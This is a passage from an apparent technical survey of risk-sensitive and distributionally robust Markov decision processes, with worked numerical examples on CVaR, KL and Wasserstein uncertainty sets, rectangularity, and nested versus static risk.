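|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (nominal) | 4 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 0.2 | −2 | 0.9 | −1.1 | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | −20 | 10.2 | −9.8 | yes | yes |
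| 2/3 | −30 | 18.7 | −11.3 | yes, the worst | yes |
| 0.69 | −31.4 | 20.1 | −11.4, the lowest | no | yes |
| 0.93 | −45.8 | 37.9 | −7.9 | no | yes, the worst |
| 1 | −50 | 46.1 | −3.9 | no | no |

### Dislike of risk and doubt about the model

The theorem equates two formulas, but agents can have different reasons for using them. An agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.15 may be certain that the gamble loses with probability 0.1 and dislike large losses. It need not believe that the gamble loses two times in three. A robust agent may be indifferent to risk but unsure of the probability.

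The two agents part ways when data arrive. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives a standard rule for choosing the size of an uncertainty set from the number of observations $n$. For KL divergence and $m$ possible outcomes, the radius is

$$r = \frac{\chi^2_{m-1,\,0.95}}{2n},$$

where the numerator is the 95% quantile of a chi-square distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. For large $n$, the set then contains the true distribution with probability of about 95%. The gamble has two outcomes, so the quantile is 3.84, and a hundred recorded plays give a radius of 0.019. Within that radius the probability of loss can reach 0.164, which leaves a mean of about 0.2, and the robust agent just accepts the gamble. With more records the set shrinks further. The CVaR agent still refuses after a million plays, because its envelope represents a preference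 and the data have no bearing on it.

The rule also shows how much the usual settings differ. A radius of 0.019 corresponds to EVaR at level 0.98, which is barely cautious. EVaR at level 0.15 has a radius of 1.9, which the rule would assign to a single observation, far too few for the large-sample approximation to be meaningful. If an agent has a decent set of records and refuses the gamble under EVaR at level 0.15, uncertainty about the estimate can hardly explain the refusal. The theorem does not determine the size of the envelope, so a designer has to decide whether it represents ignorance, risk aversion or a mix of the two.

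Risk aversion alone does not explain people's reluctance to bet on unknown odds. In Ellsberg's thought experiment, which Kuhn and colleagues describe, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown proportion of each. An agent that gives each colour a probability of one half in both urns, and applies CVaR at the same level to both, is indifferent between them. It would prefer the first urn only if it took the worst case over a larger set of distributions for the second.

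In a run of many steps, each outcome is a whole trajectory. Grand-Clément therefore warns that the envelope is a set of distributions over trajectories and is not yet an uncertainty set for the dynamics.

### Outcomes that the nominal model rules out

If a driving simulator never produces a burst tyre, the worst-case distributions for entropic risk, EVaR and CVaR also give it zero probability. Entropic risk and EVaR rely on KL divergence, which is infinite for any $q$ that gives positive probability to an event of nominal probability zero. CVaR caps each $q_i$ at $p_i/\alpha$, which is zero whenever $p_i$ is. Every convex measure that ignores events of nominal probability zero has the same limitation. If $q$ gives such an event positive probability, lowering the return in that event leaves $\rho(X)$ unchanged but lowers the average under $q$ without limit, so $D(q)$ must be infinite.

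Wasserstein distance permits a different kind of set. It measures the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between outcomes:

$$W_1(q, p) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, d(i,j).$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount of probability moved from outcome $i$ to outcome $j$, $d(i,j)$ is the distance between them, and the amounts moved must turn $p$ into $q$. The Wasserstein distance is also called the "earth mover's distance" (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*).

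Suppose a drone earns 10 if it completes a flight and loses 50 if it crashes, which happens when the wind reaches 20 metres per second. The recorded wind was 5 on 60% of days and 15 on the rest, so the drone never crashed. Every KL set around these records gives a worst-case average of 10. In a Wasserstein set based on wind speed, moving probability from 15 to 20 uses 5 units of the radius per unit of probability. A radius of 1 therefore allows a crash probability of up to 0.2, and the worst-case average is $10 - 60 \times 0.2 = -2$. The adversary moves no probability from the calm days, because that would use three times as much of the radius. Near misses in the records therefore make the agent more cautious.

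This worst case is also a minimum over a fixed convex set, so it defines a coherent risk measure on wind-dependent returns. Unlike CVaR, it depends on how close each recorded wind speed was to one that would cause a crash, not just on the nominal distribution of the return.

Gao and Kleywegt prove that whenever a worst-case distribution exists for $N$ recorded data points, there is one that moves each point to a single new value, except that it may split the probability of one point between two values. In the drone example, half of the probability at 15 moves to 20 and half stays.

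Gao and Kleywegt also show that KL divergence can be a poor measure of which errors are plausible. In their example, a camera loses contrast, so the decision maker sees only a greyer version of the true image. They compared the histogram of grey levels in this version with the histograms of the true image and of a third image too dark to show much detail. The KL divergence was 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distances were 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, so by this measure the true image is closer. KL divergence compares two histograms one grey level at a time, without accounting for which levels are neighbours.

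According to *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020), a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius includes distributions that give some probability to any chosen outcome. The more distant the outcome, the less probability the radius allows to move there. A radius of zero gives the nominal average, and a large enough radius gives the worst single outcome, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018).

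The designer must choose a distance as well as a radius, and a careless choice can make the set useless. If distance is the difference between returns, and nothing bounds the returns from below, a radius of $\varepsilon$ lowers every policy's average return by exactly $\varepsilon$, so the agent behaves as it would without the set.

### Making a risk measure robust

An agent can dislike risk and distrust its model at the same time. Moresco, Righi and Pesenti (2026), in *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets*, study the combination. They surround each return $X$ with a set $u(X)$ of alternative returns and apply the risk measure to the worst of them. In the convention for returns, the robust value is

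$$R(X) = \inf_{Y \in u(X)} \rho(Y).$$

They prove that if $\rho$ is convex and the sets $u(X)$ satisfy matching conditions, $R$ is again a convex risk measure, with the penalty

$$D_R(q) = \inf_{q'} \big\{D_\rho(q') + D_{q'}(q)\big\}.$$

Here $D_\rho$ is the penalty of the original measure, and $D_{q'}$ is the penalty of the measure that takes the worst average over $u(X)$ under the distribution $q'$. The adversary can now both distort the probabilities and replace the return, and $D_R(q)$ is the lowest combined penalty for an overall distortion $q$. If $\rho$ is coherent and $u$ scales with the return, $R$ is also coherent and has an ordinary risk envelope. The same theory therefore covers an agent that is both risk-averse and robust, with a different penalty.

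In their simplest example, $u(X)$ contains every return that differs from $X$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every outcome. The robust value is then $\rho(X) - \varepsilon$, which again ranks all policies as before. The result is more interesting if $\varepsilon$ limits the root-mean-square difference instead, so that the adversary can make a large change to a rare outcome. The deduction under a distribution $q$ becomes

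$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i p_i\,(q_i/p_i)^2}.$$

For an agent that maximises the nominal average, the square root equals one, and $\varepsilon = 2$ lowers the value of the gamble from 4 to 2. For CVaR at level 0.15, the square root is about 2.14, and the same $\varepsilon$ lowers the value from −30 to about −34.3. Mistakes about the size of a rare loss therefore affect a cautious agent more, because it gives that loss more weight.

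The conditions on $u$ exclude ignorance about how two positions depend on each other. Roughly, they require the uncertainty about a mixture of two positions to be no worse than the same mixture of their separate uncertainties. But as Moresco and colleagues point out, someone may know the distribution of each position exactly and still not know how the two depend on each other, so the mixture is uncertain although neither position is. This ignorance is important because it can cancel the whole benefit of diversification, since two copies of the gamble that always lose together are no better than one at double stakes.

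*Robust risk measures* (2026) adds random perturbations $Z$ to the return $X$ and averages $\rho(X + Z)$ over them instead of taking the worst case. Under suitable conditions, this average is another convex risk measure. If the perturbations average to zero, it is at most $\rho(X)$ and at least the worst value of $\rho(X + Z)$ over the same perturbations. Averaging is therefore a milder way to allow for errors in the return than taking the worst case, but by the dual representation the result is still a worst-case average with a penalty.

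## Uncertain dynamics and one-step risk

If an agent applies a coherent risk measure only one step ahead, to the value of its next state, the measure's envelope is a set of distributions over next states. The dynamics consist of one such distribution for each state and action, so the envelopes together form a set of alternative dynamics. The agent therefore solves a robust MDP, and the product form of the uncertainty set makes the problem tractable.

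### Robust MDPs and rectangular sets

A robust MDP replaces the single model in an MDP with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, and the agent maximises its worst-case expected return over that set. How hard this is depends mostly on the shape of the set.

A set is rectangular by state, or s-rectangular, if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s} \mathcal{P}_s.$$

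The adversary can then choose the transitions out of one state without restricting its choices in other states. A set has this property if, for any two of its models, it also contains every model that follows one of them in some states and the other in the rest. For a model drawn as a diagram, Grand-Clément's quicker check is that no uncertain parameter appears in the transitions out of more than one state.

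A set is rectangular by state and action, or sa-rectangular, if the adversary can also choose separately for each action:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{s,a}.$$

The fork described earlier shows why the difference matters. The first action leads to the good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. Only the fork has uncertain transitions, so the set is s-rectangular, but it is not sa-rectangular because both actions depend on the same $p$. With $p$ between 0.4 and 0.8, choosing between the actions by a fair coin toss at each visit guarantees 2.37. If the modeller instead lets the adversary choose the two probabilities of reaching the good state separately, from 0.4 to 0.8 for the first action and from 0.2 to 0.6 for the second, the coin toss guarantees only 1.42, because both actions can be at their worst together. The agent then does better by always taking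 the first action, which guarantees 1.89.

In terms of timing, the adversary must choose the transitions before the agent's action is drawn under s-rectangularity, but can see the action first under sa-rectangularity. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) isolates this effect in a one-step game. Stated with rewards instead of costs, the agent picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1, nature picks $p$ between 0 and 1, and the expected reward is $(1-p)a^2 + p(1-a)^2$. If nature sees $a$, the agent's best choice is $a = 1/2$, which guarantees 1/4. If nature knows only the distribution from which the agent draws $a$, the agent can guarantee 1/2 by choosing 0 or 1 with a fair coin toss. In the paper's main model nature sees the action, and the paper proves that the agent then has an optimal policy that never randomises.

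An unknown but constant $p$ cannot depend on the outcome of a coin flip, so the s-rectangular set better represents mere ignorance about the fork. The sa-rectangular set is easier to compute with, and it is the one that corresponds to one-step risk.

### The robust Bellman equation

For an sa-rectangular set, the best worst-case values satisfy

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{q \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

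The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is the minimum over next-state distributions. For an s-rectangular set, the agent chooses a distribution over actions, and the adversary then chooses the transitions for all the actions in that state together.

Grand-Clément explains why the equation is valid by fixing the agent's policy and treating the adversary as the decision maker. The adversary faces the same states, its "action" in state $s$ is an element of $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. A stationary deterministic policy for the adversary chooses one element of $\mathcal{P}_s$ for each state $s$. Because $\mathcal{P}$ is a product, these policies correspond exactly to the models in $\mathcal{P}$. Finding the worst case therefore means solving an ordinary MDP. Each backup (application of the equation's right-hand side) shrinks the error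 by a factor of $\gamma$, and a single model is the worst from every starting state.

When the agent optimises too, an s-rectangular set must also be convex to guarantee that some stationary policy is optimal. The fork with $p$ equal to either 0 or 1 is s-rectangular but not convex, and an agent with memory earned 4.29 there, while the best stationary policy earned 2.37. If $p$ can also take any value in between, the adversary can choose 0.5, so the agent learns nothing from the first move and every policy earns 2.37. For compact and convex s-rectangular sets, some stationary policy is optimal from every start, though it may have to randomise. In one of Grand-Clément's two-state examples, the best probability for an action is $\sqrt{3} - 1$, about 0.73.

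A single backup on the gamble shows how the equation changes a decision. Suppose accepting leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth −50 with probability 0.1, while declining leads to a state worth 0. There is no immediate reward, and we ignore discounting over this one step. The nominal agent values accepting at 4, so it accepts and records 4 as the value of its current state. A robust agent whose set for accepting is the CVaR envelope at level 0.15 values accepting at −30, as before, so it declines and records 0. Later backups carry that 0 to states that can lead to this one, so caution at one step can compound over a long run.

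### What fails without rectangularity

Grand-Clément illustrates the problem using two states that share an unknown probability $p$, which can take any value from 0 to 1. The agent makes one decision. In state A, its best action earns $1-p$ on average. In state B, it can take a bet that wins 1 with probability $p$ and loses 1 otherwise, or decline and receive 0.

An agent that knows it will start in B declines, because $p$ might be 0. Suppose instead that it starts in A or B with equal probability. Always declining in B guarantees 0, since $p$ might be 1, and always betting in B also guarantees 0, since $p$ might be 0. Betting half the time guarantees 0.25 whatever $p$ is:

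$$\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12(2p-1) = \tfrac14.$$

A high $p$ hurts the agent in A and helps it in B, so the bet works as a hedge. The robust Bellman equation does not account for this hedge because it uses $p=1$ in A and $p=0$ in B, a combination found in no model in the set. No single policy is now optimal for all starting probabilities.

Links between states can also make the worst case of a fixed policy NP-hard to compute. In the proof that Grand-Clément adapts, a traveller with no choices to make earns 1 on each visit home. An adversary tries to keep the traveller away from home for as long as possible by assigning probabilities to the roads out of each town, but the probabilities of arriving at each town must also sum to one. With $n$ towns, the traveller's expected return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and it can equal this bound only if the roads allow a round trip that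 visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-hard, so computing the worst case is at least as hard. Without the condition on arrivals, which links the towns, the adversary could choose the probabilities for each town separately, and ordinary dynamic programming would find the worst case.

### One-step risk as a robust MDP

Consider an agent that trusts its nominal model but dislikes risk at each step. After action $a$ in state $s$, the value of the next state, $V(S')$, is a random quantity. The agent applies a coherent risk measure to it:

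$$V(s) = \max_a \big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \rho_{s,a}\big(V(S')\big) \big\}.$$

To keep the formula short, the reward here does not depend on the next state. By the dual representation, each risk measure is a minimum over its envelope:

$$\rho_{s,a}\big(V(S')\big) = \min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} q(s')\,V(s').$$

Substituting this into the agent's equation gives the robust Bellman equation with $\mathcal{P}_{s,a} = \mathcal{Q}_{s,a}$. Every state-action pair has its own envelope and no condition links them, so the set is sa-rectangular. The converse also holds, because a minimum over any closed, convex set of distributions is a coherent risk measure. Bäuerle and Glauner prove that replacing a non-convex set with its convex hull leaves the optimal value unchanged.

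The two problems have the same values because their shared Bellman equation has only one solution. If two estimates $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $\delta$ in every state, then $V \le W + \delta$, and monotonicity and translation invariance give $\rho(V) \le \rho(W) + \delta$. A backup therefore multiplies the difference by at most $\gamma$. This argument does not use convexity, so an agent that applies VaR, which is not convex, at each step also has a valid Bellman equation. However, VaR has no dual representation, so that equation does not describe a robust MDP.

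With a convex risk measure, the penalty $D$ comes along:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{q} \Big[ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,V(s') + D_{s,a}(q) \Big] \Big\}.$$

This is the Bellman equation of a soft-robust MDP, in which the adversary may use any dynamics but pays for departing from the nominal model. Over a whole run, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \min_{P_0, P_1, \dots} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma D_{s_t,a_t}(P_t)\big)\Big].$$

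The adversary may change the dynamics at every step, and each change adds its penalty to the agent's total. If the penalty is always either zero or infinite, the problem reduces to the ordinary robust MDP.

For entropic risk, the inner minimum has a closed form:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma}{\beta} \log \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, e^{-\beta V(s')} \Big\}.$$

The planner averages exponentials instead of searching for the worst distribution. For CVaR, it only has to sort the next states by value and shift probability to the worst ones.

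The placement of the discount factor can change decisions. Under a coherent measure, discounting the next value before or after applying the measure gives the same result. Under entropic risk, discounting first gives $\gamma\,\mathrm{ERM}_{\gamma\beta}(V)$, which is less cautious than the $\gamma\,\mathrm{ERM}_{\beta}(V)$ obtained by discounting afterwards, so two programs with the same $\beta$ can behave differently if they discount at different points.

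### What each theorem covers

Nested risk measures came before their robust interpretation. In *Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems*, Shao, Gupta and Haskell (2022) credit Ruszczyński with introducing a measure that evaluates future costs through a nested sequence of one-step risk measures, and with proving that Bellman equations solve the resulting problem. The 2010 paper they cite used coherent risk measures.

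Osogami proved the link to robust MDPs for problems with a finite number of steps. He calls two problems equivalent if they have the same optimal action in each state, whatever the parameters. When the state and action determine the immediate cost, applying CVaR at every step is equivalent to solving a robust MDP in which no transition probability may exceed its nominal value by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. He extended this result to weighted averages of CVaR at different levels, and to random immediate costs, provided that the agent applies the risk measure to each immediate cost separately before adding them up.

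Osogami's other main result is that agents minimising the expected exponential of their total undiscounted cost solve a robust MDP with a KL penalty at each step. The proof relies on a special property of entropic risk, which has the same value whether it is applied to the total cost or step by step. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result does not carry over to infinite-horizon discounted problems.

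In their paper on recursive risk measures, Bäuerle and Glauner allow continuous states and unbounded costs, over finite and infinite horizons, if the risk measure is coherent and has the Fatou property and certain bounding functions control the growth of the costs. They show that the nested objective equals the worst expected total cost when an adversary chooses the distribution of the random disturbance after seeing the state and action. For a fixed policy, this worst case is a coherent risk measure of the total cost, but the measure generally depends on the policy.

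Zhang and colleagues cover convex risk measures in general, for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. The agent may use its whole history and the adversary may vary the dynamics over time, but a stationary deterministic policy is optimal for the agent and a single fixed model is optimal for the adversary.

### Randomised policies

Suppose an agent accepts the gamble with probability 1/2 and otherwise declines. Ruszczyński's formulation first mixes the two actions into one distribution over next states and then applies the risk measure. The mixture gives −50 with probability 0.05, 0 with probability 0.5 and 10 with probability 0.45. At level 0.15 its CVaR is $(0.05 \times (-50) + 0.1 \times 0)/0.15 \approx -16.7$. Zhang and colleagues instead apply the measure to each action and then take the ordinary average, which gives $\tfrac12 \times (-30) + \tfrac12 \times 0 = -15$.

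The two definitions differ in how they treat the randomness in the agent's choice of action. Ruszczyński's definition counts it as a source of risk, so the envelope surrounds the mixed distribution and changes with the policy. The matching robust MDP therefore has an uncertainty set that depends on the policy, unlike a standard robust MDP. Zhang and colleagues treat this randomness as risk-neutral and apply the risk measure only to the dynamics, so their penalty is the same for every policy.

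This matters for policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities in small steps that increase the value. The table gives the value of the gamble at level 0.15 under both definitions.

| Probability of accepting | Mix first, then CVaR | CVaR first, then average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −16.7 | −15.0 |
| 0.9 | −30.0 | −27.0 |
| 0.944 | −31.5 | −28.3 |
| 0.97 | −30.8 | −29.1 |
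| 1 | −30.0 | −30.0 |

If the agent starts out accepting with probability 0.97 and learns from the middle column, it accepts more and more often until it always accepts. This has a value of −30, while always declining has a value of 0. The values in the right-hand column lie on a straight line, so an agent learning from them learns to decline from any start.

The middle column lacks gradient dominance. A problem has this property when the gap between a policy's value and the best value is at most a constant times the largest first-order gain available from changing the policy. A policy that no small change can improve is then optimal. According to Zhang and colleagues, Huang and co-authors showed that Ruszczyński's formulation can lack this property even with finitely many states and a fully known model. Zhang and colleagues prove that their own definition has it, provided that every state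 has a positive probability of being visited under the worst-case dynamics.

From this they derive a guarantee for exact policy gradient when the policy is a table of action probabilities. The method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value after at most

$$\frac{16\,|\mathcal{A}|\,M^4}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

steps, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $M$ is large if some state is rarely visited. The guarantee is more useful as proof that the method converges than as an estimate of how fast. With 14 equally likely starting states, three actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is about $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ steps for $\varepsilon = 1$. In the authors' simulations on a ring of 14 states, the method reached the optimal policy in 67 to 234 steps.

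Requiring the exact gradient is a strong condition, because the gradient is an average over runs under the worst-case dynamics, whereas the agent's data come from the nominal dynamics. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a different method to learn from recorded data.

For deterministic policies the two definitions agree. They also give the same optimal value whenever randomising cannot improve on the best single action, as with CVaR. They can disagree for other measures, such as the mean minus a penalty for downside deviation, or when the objective includes a bonus for randomised behaviour, as in many deep learning methods. Ignoring the policy's own randomness makes the mathematics easier, but it is also a judgement about risk. The owner of a robot that randomises between a safe route and a dangerous one may well count that random choice among the risks.

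### Are rectangular sets too cautious?

The main objection to rectangular sets is that they allow every transition probability to take its worst plausible value at once. Suppose a robot must cross 20 tiles. Separate measurements put the chance of slipping on each tile at 0.1, with a standard error of 0.025, so each chance plausibly lies between about 0.05 and 0.15. The nominal model predicts 2 slips per crossing. The rectangular worst case sets all 20 tiles to 0.15 and predicts 3. If the measurement errors are independent, the average over the tiles has a standard error of 0.0056, so an average of 0.15 is about nine standard errors above the estimate. An average two standard errors above the estimate gives about 2.2 slips.

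The objection is weaker when errors have a common cause. If someone measured all the tiles dry and the floor is now wet, the tiles may well all be at 0.15. Even then, a rectangular set can make the worst case too pessimistic, because it lets a common cause push different states in opposite directions, as it did with $p$ in states A and B. The computed worst case is still a valid guarantee in all these examples, since the rectangular set contains every model in the smaller, linked set. But the agent may turn down options that are safe under every plausible model.

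The simplest fix is to use smaller sets, but this works only for some policies. In the tile example, an upper limit of 0.111 for each tile would give the right total for a robot that crosses different tiles. If the robot crosses the same tile 20 times, errors do not average out across tiles, and 3 slips is plausible. The right size for each set therefore depends on how many different transitions the policy relies on, which a rectangular set cannot account for.

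Osogami blamed part of the excess caution on the shape of the CVaR envelope, which has only one adjustable number, the level. The adversary gives no weight to good outcomes when the level is low and can barely raise the probability of bad ones when it is high. A weighted average of risk measures is more flexible. An agent that puts 90% of the weight on the mean and 10% on CVaR at level 0.15 values the gamble at $0.9 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 30 = 0.6$ and accepts it, while still giving extra weight to the loss.

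Zhang and colleagues recommend replacing hard limits with penalties when it is unclear how large the uncertainty set should be. In their simulated ring, an agent moves left or right or stays put, and may miss its target by one step. When misses were rare and $\beta$ was 0.1, the best policy was to stay at the highest reward, in a risky zone. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy was to stay in a medium-risk zone, and when misses became common it shifted to the safest zone. Zhang and colleagues then computed each policy's value under the worst dynamics within KL balls of increasing size. The soft-robust policies beat the risk-neutral one in the larger balls and did about as well as policies optimised for a hard limit. Policies with higher $\beta$ did worse in small balls and better in large ones.

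Those balls were rectangular, so the experiment cannot show whether rectangular sets are too cautious. Penalties do not fully answer the objection either. An adversary that distorts 20 transitions incurs 20 penalties, but the penalty per transition does not rise, so the adversary will distort every transition where the damage exceeds the penalty.

Coupled uncertainty sets address the objection by linking the states. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) limit how many times the dynamics can depart from the nominal model. If at most 3 of the 20 tiles can be worse than measured, the worst case is 2.15 slips. Their later k-rectangular sets generalise the idea. Once the adversary has chosen the transitions in some states, the set of transitions still possible in the other states is one of at most $k$ sets. Ordinary rectangularity is the case $k = 1$.

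Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is, in a precise sense, the weakest condition under which the usual dynamic programming works. The standard way to apply dynamic programming to a coupled set is to enlarge the state. For the tiles, the state would record the robot's position and the number of departures the adversary has left, and the robust Bellman equation then holds for these larger states.

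A policy can use this count only if the agent can tell when the dynamics have departed from the nominal model. That is a reasonable assumption for a broken machine or a closed road, but much less so for the tiles, because a single slip gives little evidence of whether the chance of slipping was 0.1 or 0.15.

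## Risk of the whole return and risk at every step

An agent that solves the robust Bellman equation applies its risk measure at every step, to the value of the next state. Researchers call this nested risk. People who ask for a cautious agent usually simply want its bad runs not to be too bad. That calls for static risk, which applies the measure once, to the return of the whole run. The two agree when a run has a single step, but over longer runs they can differ by more than a factor of ten. Only nested risk corresponds to a rectangular uncertainty set.

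### Repeating the gamble

Suppose an agent must play the earlier gamble several times, winning 10 or losing 50 each time, with independent results and no discounting. Nested CVaR at level 0.15 is calculated backwards from the last play, which has a value of −30 whatever happened before. By translation invariance, each earlier play adds another −30. Static CVaR instead averages the total return over the worst 15% of runs.

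| Plays | Mean | Static CVaR, level 0.15 | Nested CVaR, level 0.15 | Entropic risk, $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −30 | −30 | −11.4 |
| 2 | 8 | −44 | −60 | −22.7 |
| 20 | 80 | −56 | −600 | −227 |
| 100 | 400 | 110 | −3,000 | −1,135 |

Over twenty plays, the worst 15% of runs contain 4.27 losses on average, so their average return is $200 - 60 \times 4.27 \approx -56$. A return of −600 or worse would take at least 14 losses, which has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Over a hundred plays, luck averages out enough that even the worst 15% of runs make an average profit of 110. An agent that maximises static CVaR would therefore accept all hundred plays, even though the nested value falls by 30 with each one.

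The nested value also depends on how the designer divides time into steps. If the agent learns the results of all twenty plays at the end, the series is a single step and its nested CVaR is −56. If the agent learns each result as it comes, the nested CVaR is −600, although the probability of each return is the same. A robot that updates its plan ten times a second can therefore act far more cautiously than one that updates once a second, even if both use CVaR at level 0.15.

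### Time consistency and law invariance

A risk measure is law invariant if its value depends only on the probability distribution of the return. Static CVaR is law invariant but nested CVaR is not, as the two ways of reporting the twenty plays show. Nested CVaR has the advantage of being time consistent, which means that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best later.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which static CVaR is not time consistent. An agent's first move earns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a state B. In B, the agent can take a sure 0 or a bet that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, the worst 10% of runs are those that pass through B, so CVaR at level 0.1 is the average return in those runs. That average is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.7$ with the bet and 0 without it,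 so the agent plans to bet. If it reaches B and applies CVaR at the same level to the remaining return, the bet is worth −2 and the agent takes the 0.

Gagne and Dayan compare three kinds of agent. The first uses the same CVaR level at every stage and abandons its plans in this way. The second commits at the start and adjusts the level as it goes. On reaching B, it raises the level from 0.1 to 1, because every run through B already belongs to the worst tenth, so only the average over those runs matters. The third uses nested CVaR and never reverses its plans, but its caution compounds. In an extended version of the problem, it accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a very small chance of losing 5.

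Inconsistency can leave an agent worse off even if the agent foresees it. Suppose the agent may stop before any of the hundred plays. Playing all of them has a static CVaR of 110, but an agent that reapplies the 0.15 level before each play will refuse the last one, which it then values at −30. Knowing this, it treats the ninety-ninth play as the last and refuses that too, and so on back to the first, so it never plays and ends up with 0.

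Commitment avoids this loss, but it can produce behaviour a designer may not want. The committed agent becomes risk-neutral once things have gone badly enough, as it did in B. After an expensive accident, a robot would take chances it had refused before.

In 2009, Kupper and Schachermayer proved that essentially only entropic risk and its two limits, the expectation and the worst case, are both law invariant and time consistent. The theorem requires sufficiently rich randomness over time. Roughly, time consistency lets an agent replace a later gamble with its value without changing any earlier choice, and law invariance makes that value depend only on the gamble's probabilities. Together, these properties imply the independence axiom of expected utility, which CVaR violates. The value of a gamble must then be the sure amount whose utility equals the gamble's expected utility. Translation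 invariance leaves only linear and exponential utility functions, which give the expectation and entropic risk.

The entropic column in the table is therefore the same whether the agent evaluates the series all at once or play by play. But the agent gets no benefit from averaging over many plays. Each play lowers the entropic value by another 11.4, so an agent that refuses one play also refuses a hundred.

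Discounting complicates even this case because it shrinks later rewards. An agent that applies entropic risk to the whole discounted return must therefore use the risk parameter $\gamma^t\beta$ at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the parameter falls to about 0.006 after twenty steps. The agent becomes less cautious over time, and its best action can depend on the time step as well as the state.

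### One budget for the whole run

The envelope of static CVaR contains distributions over whole trajectories. Chow and colleagues translated this envelope into a limit on changes to the dynamics. Let $\hat P_t$ be the adversary's transition probabilities at step $t$. Along every trajectory of $T$ steps, they must satisfy

$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\hat P_t(s_{t+1})}{P(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

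Under static CVaR, the adversary has one budget of $1/\alpha$ for the whole run. If it makes one transition on a trajectory four times as likely, it has only a quarter of the budget left for the others. Chow and colleagues summarise this limit as "the worst cannot happen at each time". Under nested CVaR, the adversary has a fresh budget of $1/\alpha$ at every step. Over twenty steps at level 0.15, it could multiply the probability of a trajectory by up to $3 \times 10^{16}$, compared with at most 6.7 under static CVaR.

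This explains the numbers in the table. The nested adversary raises the probability of loss to 2/3 on every play. The static adversary has to spread its budget across the plays, so it raises the average frequency of losses from 0.1 to only 0.21 over twenty plays and 0.15 over a hundred.

With two plays, the static adversary sets the probability of losing the first to 0.533. If the agent loses, the adversary has nearly exhausted its budget and can raise the probability of a second loss only from 0.1 to 0.125. If the agent wins, the adversary makes the second play a certain loss. The agent then loses twice with probability $0.533 \times 0.125 = 0.067$ and loses exactly once otherwise, for an average of $-100 \times 0.067 - 40 \times 0.933 = -44$.

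The adversary's probabilities for the second play depend on the result of the first, even if the state does not record that result. Chow and colleagues wrote each ratio as a function of the time step and two successive states, which is too narrow here because no adversary that ignores the first result can push the average down to −44 within the budget. Grand-Clément lets the transition probabilities depend on the whole history. He also notes that the product links the choices in different states, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular and the ordinary robust Bellman equation does not apply.

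EVaR also has a single budget for the run. In Grand-Clément's formulation, the KL divergence of the adversary's transition probabilities from the nominal ones, summed over the steps and averaged over the adversary's own trajectories, may not exceed $-\log\alpha$. Entropic risk replaces this budget with a penalty on divergence that is summed over the steps. Earlier divergence therefore does not limit later divergence, and the problem splits into separate steps.

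### Carrying the risk level in the state

The remaining budget is a single number, which suggests adding it to the state. Chow and colleagues did this using a result by Pflug and Pichler. For a fixed policy, the CVaR of the return splits over the next state:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_q \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha(s')}(X \mid s'), \qquad \alpha(s') = \alpha\,\frac{q(s')}{P(s,a,s')}.$$

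Here $q$ ranges over the CVaR envelope for the next state. If the adversary makes a state more likely, the risk level there rises, so less of the budget remains. In the two-play example, the level goes from 0.15 to 0.8 after a loss and to 0.078 after a win. At level 0.8, the second gamble has a CVaR of 2.5, so a first loss gives a total of −47.5. At level 0.078, its CVaR is −50, so a first win gives a total of −40. Weighting these totals by 0.533 and 0.467 gives −44 again.

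Chow and colleagues then put a choice of action into the recursion. With $y$ for the current risk level and the reward depending only on state and action, it reads

$$V(s,y) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_q \sum_{s'} q(s')\, V\Big(s',\, y\,\frac{q(s')}{P(s,a,s')}\Big)\Big\}.$$

The approach was attractive in practice because the extra variable always lies between 0 and 1, so a program can store values for a modest number of levels and interpolate between them. Chow and colleagues used 21 levels for each state of a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles. They also claimed that one solution gives the optimal policy for every starting state and every risk level.

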